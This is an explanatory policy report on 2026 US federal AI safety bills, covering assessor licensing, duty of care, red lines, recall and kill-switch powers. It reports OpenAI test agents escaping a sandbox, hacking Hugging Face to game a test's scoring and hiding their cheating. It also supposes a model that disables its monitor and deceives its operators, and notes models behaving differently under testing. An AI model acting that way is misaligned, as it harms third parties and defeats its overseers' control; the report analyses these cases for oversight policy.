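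A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the assessors. The June draft gave that job to the director of CAISI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary, whereas the head of Romney's review office would have needed Senate confirmation. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules for licensing assessors and minimum requirements for company plans, and could raise but not lower the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending.

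To get a licence, an assessor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain which tests and methods it would use. It could lose the licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the second case, it could keep the licence if it showed that it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate fix, but the developer had failed to act. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach to oversight, argues that competing assessors will improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a statute.

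Competition could also make assessors more lenient. Developers choose and pay their assessors, so one known to be strict may lose customers to one that is easier to please. Credit-rating agencies worked under a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis and gave high ratings to many bad securities. The sponsors saw this danger, and their bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report on the assessor market from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. But the bill also shields licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over a death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. An assessor would therefore have little to fear except losing its licence. Letting the Commerce Department assign assessors to companies would remove much of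 the incentive to be lenient.

*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, warns that a shortage of assessors could hold up new companies. Under the bill's timetable, an under secretary who disliked the scheme could also prevent it from ever starting by licensing nobody, because the duty to hire an assessor begins no earlier than a year after the under secretary licenses the first one with room for a client.

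Assessors would also have to apply an odd standard, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, allowing for the size and probability of both. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a model expected to bring its users $20 billion in benefits would pass. It would still pass if the chance were 1 in 100. On this reading, the more profitable a model is expected to be, the more danger the bill would allow, and the best source for the profit forecast is the company. Nobody knows how to estimate the probability of such a disaster reliably either, so an assessor could reach almost any conclusion.

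Even a highly critical report may change little. After receiving one, the company has 14 days to tell the assessor what it has done or will do about the findings, and the assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The company must send the findings and the opinion to the Commerce Department within 30 days of the original report, and publish a summary and a redacted copy. Skipping these steps can bring a fine of up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting the assessor's advice. The under secretary's rules might close part of this gap. Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

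The size tests leave another gap because a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $30 billion on a powerful system, but had no product and no affiliate with revenue, would stay in the lowest tier. As long as it released nothing, its only routine duty would be to report incidents. For companies in the top tier, the assessor's work covers models used inside the company as well as those on sale, whereas S. 2938 bars deployment only outside the developer's custody.

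Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville professor who studies AI safety, called the bill a "positive step" for recognising that frontier AI needs dedicated oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has argued that third-party audits alone are not enough and is pressing for mandatory government review of the most advanced models, according to Amuse on X, which cited the *Washington Examiner*.

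The FRONTIER Act's sponsor and five initial cosponsors, including Trahan, were split evenly between the two parties, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

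The election changed the negotiations over the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, noted that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting it and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would leave stricter state laws in place, require more incident reporting, and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. A Democratic House can pass such a bill without Obernolte, but without Republican partners the bill has little chance in the Senate or with the president.

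### The Senate talks of September 2026

Thune and Klobuchar returned to the subject in 2026, this time with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed their effort as a revived AI safety bill. Their discussions went well beyond the self-certification of 2023. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

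The core of the plan was a duty of care. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, such as nuclear and biological weapons, according to two Senate aides cited in Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable precautions, like the one a doctor owes a patient, and courts usually decide what it requires case by case. Hartzog had asked Congress for one in 2023, but his was meant to stop companies from exploiting their users.

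The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, and could have sent government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". Congress wouldn't need to keep rewriting a general duty as the technology changes. But the industry has few settled safety practices, so judges might treat whatever the other large laboratories do as reasonable. If all of them were careless in the same way, the duty would achieve little.

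The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, and the company to be able to challenge the decision in federal court. They had not settled how strong the blocking power should be. Much would have depended on who had to go to court first. If the company had to sue to lift a block, its model would stay off the market during the case, whereas under Anthropic's draft bill the model could stay on the market until the government won a court order.

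The three senators described different bills in public. Cruz wrote of catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, while Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to "verify and test models". On 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups went further in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asking the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits. They pointed to loss-of-control incidents with models that companies had not yet released, and a rule that applies only at release would come too late to prevent such incidents.

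The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz said that the two sides had no agreement and that any markup would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). President Trump had already suggested that he would not sign new rules, since he thought existing law gave the government enough power over technology companies.

There is no sign that the senators introduced legislation. Crowell & Moring's 18 November survey of proposals on frontier model safety listed none from them. That month, Cruz spoke of common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. He will have lost the committee chair by then.

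Another Senate effort failed at about the same time. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had proposed a SAFE AI Act in July. It would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, lead a process for testing and verifying models. Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that a Republican objection had blocked the bill. One objection is enough to stop a bill brought up for passage by unanimous consent, so this is little evidence of how many Republicans opposed it.

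### One model under three schemes

Suppose each scheme has become law and is fully in effect. A company has finished training a new model with 3 × 10^26 operations and wants to sell access to it next month. Over the past three years, the company has earned $20 billion and spent $15 billion on AI development, which puts it in the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

| Scheme | Who tests the model | When | Who can stop its release |
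|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | The Energy Department, with outside testers where feasible | Whenever the department arranges it | Nobody, if the company takes part and supplies what the Secretary requests |
| FRONTIER Act | The company, and a private assessor that reviews its safeguards | The company under its own plan; the assessor reports at least every six months | The commerce secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
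| Senate talks | The company, and government auditors if the commerce secretary sends them | Undecided | The government, subject to a challenge in federal court |

Suppose that in a small share of trials the model switches off the software that monitors it and hides this from its operators. Government testers under S. 2938 would be looking for this behaviour. The department would describe it in its report and recommend safeguards, but the company could still sell the model, and Congress might not learn of the result until the next annual update to the plan.

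Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor might not have examined the model yet. It reports on a schedule, and the company could release the model between reports after publishing its own risk assessment. If the assessor learned of the behaviour and decided that it undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have to file a supplemental report within seven days. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment. But the sale would remain legal unless the commerce secretary issued an emergency order. The assessor would have to refer the case for such an order only if it thought catastrophe was imminent, and a model that occasionally deceives its operators in a laboratory may not meet that test.

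Under the negotiators' plan, the government might have caught the problem sooner, because the commerce secretary could have asked why it was reasonable to sell such a model. The government's power to then block the sale would have depended on clauses that nobody had agreed on, whereas a licensing agency could have withheld its approval.

### Is a test with a deployment bar a licence?

S. 2938 looks the most like a licensing law, because a company that does not comply may not deploy its model. But it is formally weaker than licensing, because the Secretary of Energy could not refuse a model for being unsafe.

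In practice the Secretary might have more power than that. The bill does not define participation, so an official could argue that a company stops participating if it releases a model before testing ends. Since the tests have no time limit, the official could then delay a model for months without ruling that it is dangerous, and the bill provides no appeal. For a developer, this would be worse than an ordinary licence with a deadline and written reasons for refusal. An official who disliked the programme could instead request almost nothing and let every model through. If Congress ever marks up the bill, it should add a time limit for testing and specify whether developers must wait for the results.

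The FRONTIER Act would license inspectors rather than developers. Large companies would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details. The bill gives the under secretary no express power to reject a complete statement because a model is dangerous, and the fine for failing to file is only $10,000 a day.

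The three schemes also differ in who bears the burden of proof, which Russell wanted to put on providers. S. 2938 would make the government gather the evidence but give it no way to act on a bad result. The FRONTIER Act would make a company pay for an independent opinion, but the commerce secretary would have to justify any order to stop. The unfinished Senate plan came closest to Russell's idea, because a company would have had to prove on request that its precautions were reasonable.

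## Did any bill ban self-replication or system intrusion?

No member of the 118th or 119th Congress appears to have introduced a bill that forbids AI systems to copy themselves. Members sponsored a bill on Russell's other technical red line, breaking into computers, only in October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into another company's computers. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, for instance by writing code and logging in to websites.) The bill would punish companies for carelessness but would not ban AI break-ins outright.

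### Why Russell wanted to ban behaviour

Russell proposed red lines because nobody could define the dangerous systems. Both behaviours he singled out on technical grounds would weaken human control. A system that copies itself onto other machines is hard to switch off, and one that breaks into other computers can gain resources its operators never gave it.

Russell expected the ban to push companies to research how to control their models, since a company that cannot predict its model's behaviour cannot show that the model will never copy itself. He thought the methods available in 2023 were far too weak for that. Training ChatGPT on people's ratings of answers had made harmful answers rarer but had not eliminated them. Russell was willing to keep a product off the market if its provider could not meet the standard.

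Congress has mostly preferred bans on certain uses of AI to Russell's proposed bans on behaviour and Bengio's proposed bans on capability. Bans on use restrict what people may do with AI but don't limit the system itself.

### What the bills forbid

S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, treats self-replication only as something to study. The bill lists "self-replication capabilities" among the test results that the Secretary of Energy would analyse in a plan for permanent oversight. A developer could still release a model that copied itself in every test. The FRONTIER Act similarly treats the evasion of human control as a risk for companies to manage.

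Bans on particular uses of AI are much more common. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of pending bills, includes a bill to ban digital impersonation with intent to defraud and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a right to control AI-made copies of their voice or likeness. An earlier edition lists a bill to ban AI-made child pornography and one from Lieu to raise the penalties for financial crimes committed with AI. Congress has enacted at least one such ban, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. In most of these bills the offender is a person who misuses a tool, so lawmakers can adapt existing offences.

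One ban on AI behaviour has cleared a committee, but it does not address loss of control. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Senator Hawley's GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, according to his office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. It would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, which Russell had requested in 2023. Like Russell's red lines, it would hold the provider responsible for what the system does. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote, whereas self-replication had no victims who could attend.

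### Nuclear launch decisions

Of the bans aimed at catastrophe, the one that went furthest would keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Russell mentioned the idea in a footnote. He thought a general ban on autonomous weapons looked politically difficult, but he saw an opening for this one because the United States and China had both said that AI should not decide on a nuclear launch.

Lieu, Buck and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, had already introduced such a bill in the House, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced it in the Senate. AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) dates the House version to 26 April 2023, three months before Russell testified, and lists 5 Republican and 20 Democratic cosponsors. The bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), would have barred federal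 spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". The ban would also have covered selecting targets for a nuclear launch, according to Congress Docket's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), which lists no action on the Senate version after its referral to the Armed Services Committee.

A weaker version of the 2023 bill, which kept its principle but dropped the ban on spending, became law in December 2024 in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Section 1638 sets out a US policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, and that the requirement for positive human action in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons should remain intact, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The section's title calls it a "sense of Congress", the usual label for a statement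 of opinion, and a policy about what should happen is easier to set aside than a ban on spending. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from an advocacy group that worked on the provision, therefore goes too far in claiming that it ensures human control over the final decision.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026. Its draft of the act for fiscal year 2027 would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority accepted the wording, which came largely from a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, had proposed the same ban in March, along with one on domestic mass surveillance, according to her office's *AI Guardrails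 Act 1 Pager* (2026). The committee's draft is narrower than the 2023 bill in one respect, because it does not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets.

The draft had not become law by mid-November. The House narrowly passed its own defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's bill in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the act's future as uncertain.

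This ban probably got as far as it did because it requires so little change. It binds only the government and takes no product from any company, and the 2023 bill would have written into law what the Pentagon had already adopted in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as ExecutiveGov (2023) reported. The committee chose differently when a ban would have required the military to give something up. Russell wanted to forbid algorithms that can decide to kill, but the June draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, while requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a way for operators to intervene, the Arms Control Association reported.

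### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to store and share AI models and code. Russell had wanted to forbid this kind of intrusion. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 carried out the attack.

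Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents wanted answers to help them finish an assignment, and that they tried to hide their cheating while telling one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. METR's August report concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked. On either account, they used another company's computers to try to get a better score. OpenAI blamed "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" and called the episode the most severe of its kind that it had found, as quoted in Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

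In another case, independent researchers linked OpenAI agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and OpenAI said it was investigating. According to Dickinson Wright, agents also targeted an Australian government website and reportedly tried to hack the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The Hugging Face attack closely fits Russell's description of "cyberinfiltration." The many agents involved were parallel copies that OpenAI was running for its test, so the attack is not evidence of self-replication. It also exposed a gap in Russell's proposal, which set conditions for putting a system on the market and penalized violations by removing it. The attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so there was no product to withdraw. Bengio's plan to make it a crime even to develop systems with dangerous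 capabilities would have covered that model, if a court had agreed that its capabilities counted as dangerous.

### Standards for finding agents

Members of Congress quickly used the break-in to argue for several kinds of bills. Warner cited it when he introduced his AI AGENT Act on 21 July, although he had published a draft on 29 June, before the attack. Lieu responded with a bill that would require AI companies to maintain a kill switch.

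Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. It directs NIST to write standards that help organisations find every AI agent on their networks, verify who built it, monitor what it does and revoke its access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Gottheimer's office, 2026). The standards would be guidance for everyone else.

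The bill forbids no behaviour and puts no duty on a developer whose agents escape. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) overstates what the bill does in its headline. The bill might help a company in Hugging Face's position notice an intruder sooner, since the standards would cover the detection of data theft and of agents that exceed their approved limits. The identity checks would help less, because an agent that is breaking in has no reason to present its credentials. Palo Alto Networks, a corporate supporter, welcomed the bill as the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act", which describes the contents better than the official title. Other backers have a commercial interest in the standards. Infoblox, which sells services based on the internet's domain name system, praised the bill for promoting standards built on that system.

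### A ban on superintelligence

The bill from Sanders and Casar is the clearest ban on a capability that any member has proposed. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy "artificial superintelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Sanders's office, defines this as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the firm.

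Russell had warned that nobody knows how to write such a definition, and the one in the Sanders–Casar summary supports his point. It resembles the definition in S. 2938, but that bill counts a system as superintelligent only if it can also operate autonomously for long stretches and could potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. Under the Sanders–Casar summary, matching human performance is enough. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale in 2026 meet that test, since they do many kinds of intellectual work as well as most people. A defence lawyer could reply that they still fail at tasks any office worker can do. The other half of the definition is closer to what the sponsors fear, but safely testing whether a system meets it would be very hard.

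Under the bill, the new department would "supervise the removal" of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks or subverting shutdown commands. MeriTalk described the bill as prohibiting systems that have such capabilities, which is stricter than the sponsors' summary. Removing the ability to hack is harder than it sounds, because safety training can teach a model to refuse to hack without erasing its ability to do so, and defenders need the same skill to find and repair weaknesses in software.

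Sanders and Casar had not released the full text when they announced the plan on 3 September, and Axios reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would attract. The bill's main practical effect so far may be to make proposals for audits and liability look moderate by comparison.

### Does computer-crime law already cover it?

A reasonable objection to Russell's red line is that Congress already made hacking a federal crime in the 1980s. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and it lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000. A person who orders an agent to break into a bank's computers commits a crime, using the agent as a tool.

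The act generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove when nobody ordered the intrusion and the company did not know what its agents were doing, Dickinson Wright explained. Prosecutors cannot charge the agent itself, because it is not a legal person. Victims can still sue for negligence or argue that the agent was a defective product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. By November 2026 OpenAI faced at least two lawsuits over its conduct. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued under California's computer-crime and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general sued both the company and Sam Altman personally, and wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

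Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October to close the gap in federal law (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Operators who knowingly run an agent would be liable if it "recklessly" causes damage. That wording seems to make liability depend on whether the software was reckless, which no court could decide. Hawley's account in the *Washington Post* made more sense, because it based liability on whether the user had deployed the agent recklessly (MeriTalk). The US attorney general and state attorneys general could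 also sue to stop a company from committing hacking offences.

Hawley had tried a broader version of the idea in 2025, in a bill with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin that would have classified AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. He presented the new plan at a subcommittee hearing on 30 September, where he said he did not know whether AI threatens human existence. His argument that a company should pay for the damage its dangerous products cause does not depend on the answer.

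If Hawley and Murphy's bill had applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have struggled to deny knowing that its agents could hack, since leading developers routinely test for that ability. The case would have depended on whether an environment that was meant to be isolated, but wasn't, counts as a reasonable safeguard. OpenAI could have defended itself by citing its competitors' practices. Russell's rule would not have allowed this defence, because the break-in itself would have been the violation. But the bill, as described, does not depend on whether a model is on the market, so it could cover the internal research model that Russell's rule would have missed.

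The bill's penalties are both its attraction and its weak point. Murphy said that heads of AI companies should develop AI responsibly or "face prison time". But criminal law normally requires a guilty mind, and "reasonable safeguards" is a vague standard for sending someone to prison. Civil damages fit that standard better, although they come only after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

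The bill's prospects looked poor in the autumn of 2026. At the hearing, the Republican senators Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed competition with China, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. No federal statute on liability for AI agents existed when Dickinson Wright surveyed the law on 9 November.

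### Can a law define self-replication?

No sponsor has taken up self-replication, perhaps partly because it has no legal definition, while intrusion has one built on decades of cases about what counts as authorised access. A law against copying would also forbid ordinary uses of software. A company that serves a model to millions of people starts new copies when demand rises, an agent may split a job among several helpers that run on the same model, and engineers make backups.

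The obvious fix is to borrow the idea of authorisation from computer-crime law. A statute could forbid an AI system from copying its own weights, or otherwise starting new instances of itself, on any computer where neither its developer nor its operator has permitted it to run. This would not cover ordinary scaling and backups, or theft of the weights by a human, which is already a crime.

Some cases would still be hard to decide. Suppose a user gives an agent a credit card and tells it to rent whatever servers it needs, and the agent rents one and installs a copy of an open model there to keep working after the user logs off. The user authorised the rental but probably not the copy. A drafter could require specific permission for each new copy, though that would be less convenient. Congress regularly solves drafting problems like this, and this one is far easier than defining superintelligence.

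### Can a company show compliance before release?

Russell wanted providers to show, before selling a system, that it will not cross a red line, but testing cannot fully show this. If a model completes 1,000 test tasks without breaking into anything, and the tasks are independent and resemble real use, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true break-in rate is below about 3 in 1,000 tasks. A model that performs a million tasks a day could still break in up to 3,000 times a day. More tests lower this limit but never bring it to zero. A model that can tell when it is being tested may also behave better during tests than it will later.

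The tests can also cause the harm they are meant to detect. A developer has to give agents some chance to break out of a closed environment to learn whether they will, and at OpenAI they succeeded. Closer monitoring has limits too. According to Krishnan, METR's president, Chris Painter, told the September hearing that agents work so fast and in such volume that humans often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

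Taken literally, Russell's standard would keep every current language model off the market. He hoped for systems that engineers could mathematically prove safe, but he conceded that research on such proofs had little overlap with the way companies build AI. A legislator unwilling to halt the industry could set a maximum rate of violations instead. That might work for defamation, where one more false statement does limited damage, but it works badly for self-replication, because a single copy that escapes and keeps copying itself may be enough to cause serious damage.

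It is more practical to enforce the red line after a violation, with withdrawal as the penalty. This gives the company a reason to invest in control even though nobody can certify success in advance, but it also gives the company a reason to ignore violations, because an unrecorded violation carries no penalty. Painter urged companies to tell the public more about incidents of unwanted behaviour, but a red line could easily lead them to disclose less unless the law punished concealment more heavily than the violation itself.

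## Can the government recall or shut down an AI system?

No federal law expressly lets the government recall an AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A month later, House members introduced two bills that would create an explicit shutdown power, and Anthropic has since drafted a third.

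Russell made separate requests for recall, which removes a product from the market, and for a termination obligation, which stops a running system. A recalled model could keep running inside the company that built it, and a company could shut down one runaway copy while still selling the product.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal asked whether legislation should include the termination request, which Microsoft had called "safety brakes". Amodei agreed, but most of his answer was about recall. Blumenthal also pointed out that AI companies, unlike airlines, had no duty to report failures, and all three witnesses wanted one. Russell added that reporting has to come before any recall, since a regulator can't act on a fault it doesn't know about.

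### How recalls work for cars and medical devices

Carmakers announce most recalls themselves, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order one. It investigates, lets the company respond, and then decides whether the car has a safety defect. If the company refuses to comply, the dispute goes to a federal district court, where the government has to prove the defect again. In 1983 the government sued General Motors to force a recall of about 1.1 million cars from the 1980 model year because it believed their rear brakes could lock. The government lost in 1987, after the cars had been on the road for about seven years.

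The Food and Drug Administration can move much faster against a medical device. If it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause death or serious harm to health, it orders the company to immediately stop distributing the device and tell hospitals to stop using it. The company can have a hearing within ten days, and the agency can extend the order to a recall only after giving the company that opportunity. The agency must leave a device in hospitals if removing it would be more dangerous. The company can challenge the final order in court.

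The device procedure is the better template for AI because it stops the product before the dispute is argued. Its exception for hospitals also matters, since a business or public service that depends on an AI model could be badly harmed if the model were suddenly withdrawn.

### Hosted models and published weights

A developer can recall a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, more thoroughly than a carmaker can recall a car. Amodei told the senators that such a developer can monitor how people use the model, change what it will do, or cut off a user. Blumenthal's worry about consumers who ignore recalls doesn't apply, because customers have nothing to return. Switching off the model also stops any agents that depend on it for their next step, although programs those agents have already installed on other machines may keep running.

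None of this works for published weights, since existing copies would still run even if the developer and every website removed the file. Car regulators can find owners through registration records, but nobody keeps a comparable list of people who have downloaded a model, and they can modify it, rename it and pass it on. A termination obligation fails for both published and stolen weights for the same reason.

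### Recall powers before 2026

No member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill between 2023 and 2025 that would have let an agency recall a frontier model because it had proved dangerous. The Romney bill and S. 2938 could each block the deployment of some models, but neither expressly lets the government withdraw a model from customers after a new danger is discovered. California's legislature went further on shutdown with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

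The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, already had a narrower remedy. In 2021 it made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete facial recognition models built with customers' photos. The commission has used this remedy to punish misuse of data and careless deployment. It would be poorly suited to withdrawing a model whose developer had broken no consumer protection law.

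### The suspension of Anthropic's models

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, its newest public model, and Mythos 5, a more capable related model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, presumably because it had no quick way to check its customers' nationality. Its other models stayed available.

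The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that the order's most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such "is-informed" letters to firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which explains how the order could apply inside Anthropic's offices. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls of this kind.

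Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said that officials gave it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it saw were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could also find them. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified.

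The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models, including by sharing them with foreigners in the United States, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Lutnick said publicly that the talks had ensured "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, in *Fortune*). Access began to return on 1 July.

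The episode showed that the government can, in practice, shut down a hosted model, since one letter removed a leading product within hours. But export control works poorly as a safety law. It restricts foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American who wanted to misuse the models could have kept access. It generally does not cover software that anyone can already download. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules on court review, so a company that wants to challenge one has little beyond constitutional claims.

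Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow jailbreak and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but asked for a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. They presented it as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role. The attack therefore did more to draw attention to the bill than to prompt its drafting.

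The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, to write rules within 90 days. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, suspend particular users, and shut the whole system down. The bill initially covers systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers the technology through a hosted service or something similar and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A company that publishes weights for others to run would probably not be covered, though the department could change the definitions. Rep. Ted Lieu defended the focus on hosted systems in August, saying that advanced models with unpublished weights were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed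 this year* (2026)).

The secretary could order a shutdown or a milder step after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds require no damage and include a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism, or gaining access to its own weights without permission. This list comes closer to Russell's worries than anything in the earlier bills.

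The bill still does less than Russell asked. He wanted companies to be required to use the switch if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself. The bill only requires them to have one and leaves its use to the secretary, who must wait for an incident. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the power in the bill's text.

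The attack on Hugging Face might not qualify as an incident under the bill. The definition excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were being tested when they escaped. The government could reply that the exclusion covers only testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. OpenAI could then argue that the bill didn't cover its internal research model because the company had never offered it to customers. The sponsors could fix each problem with one sentence.

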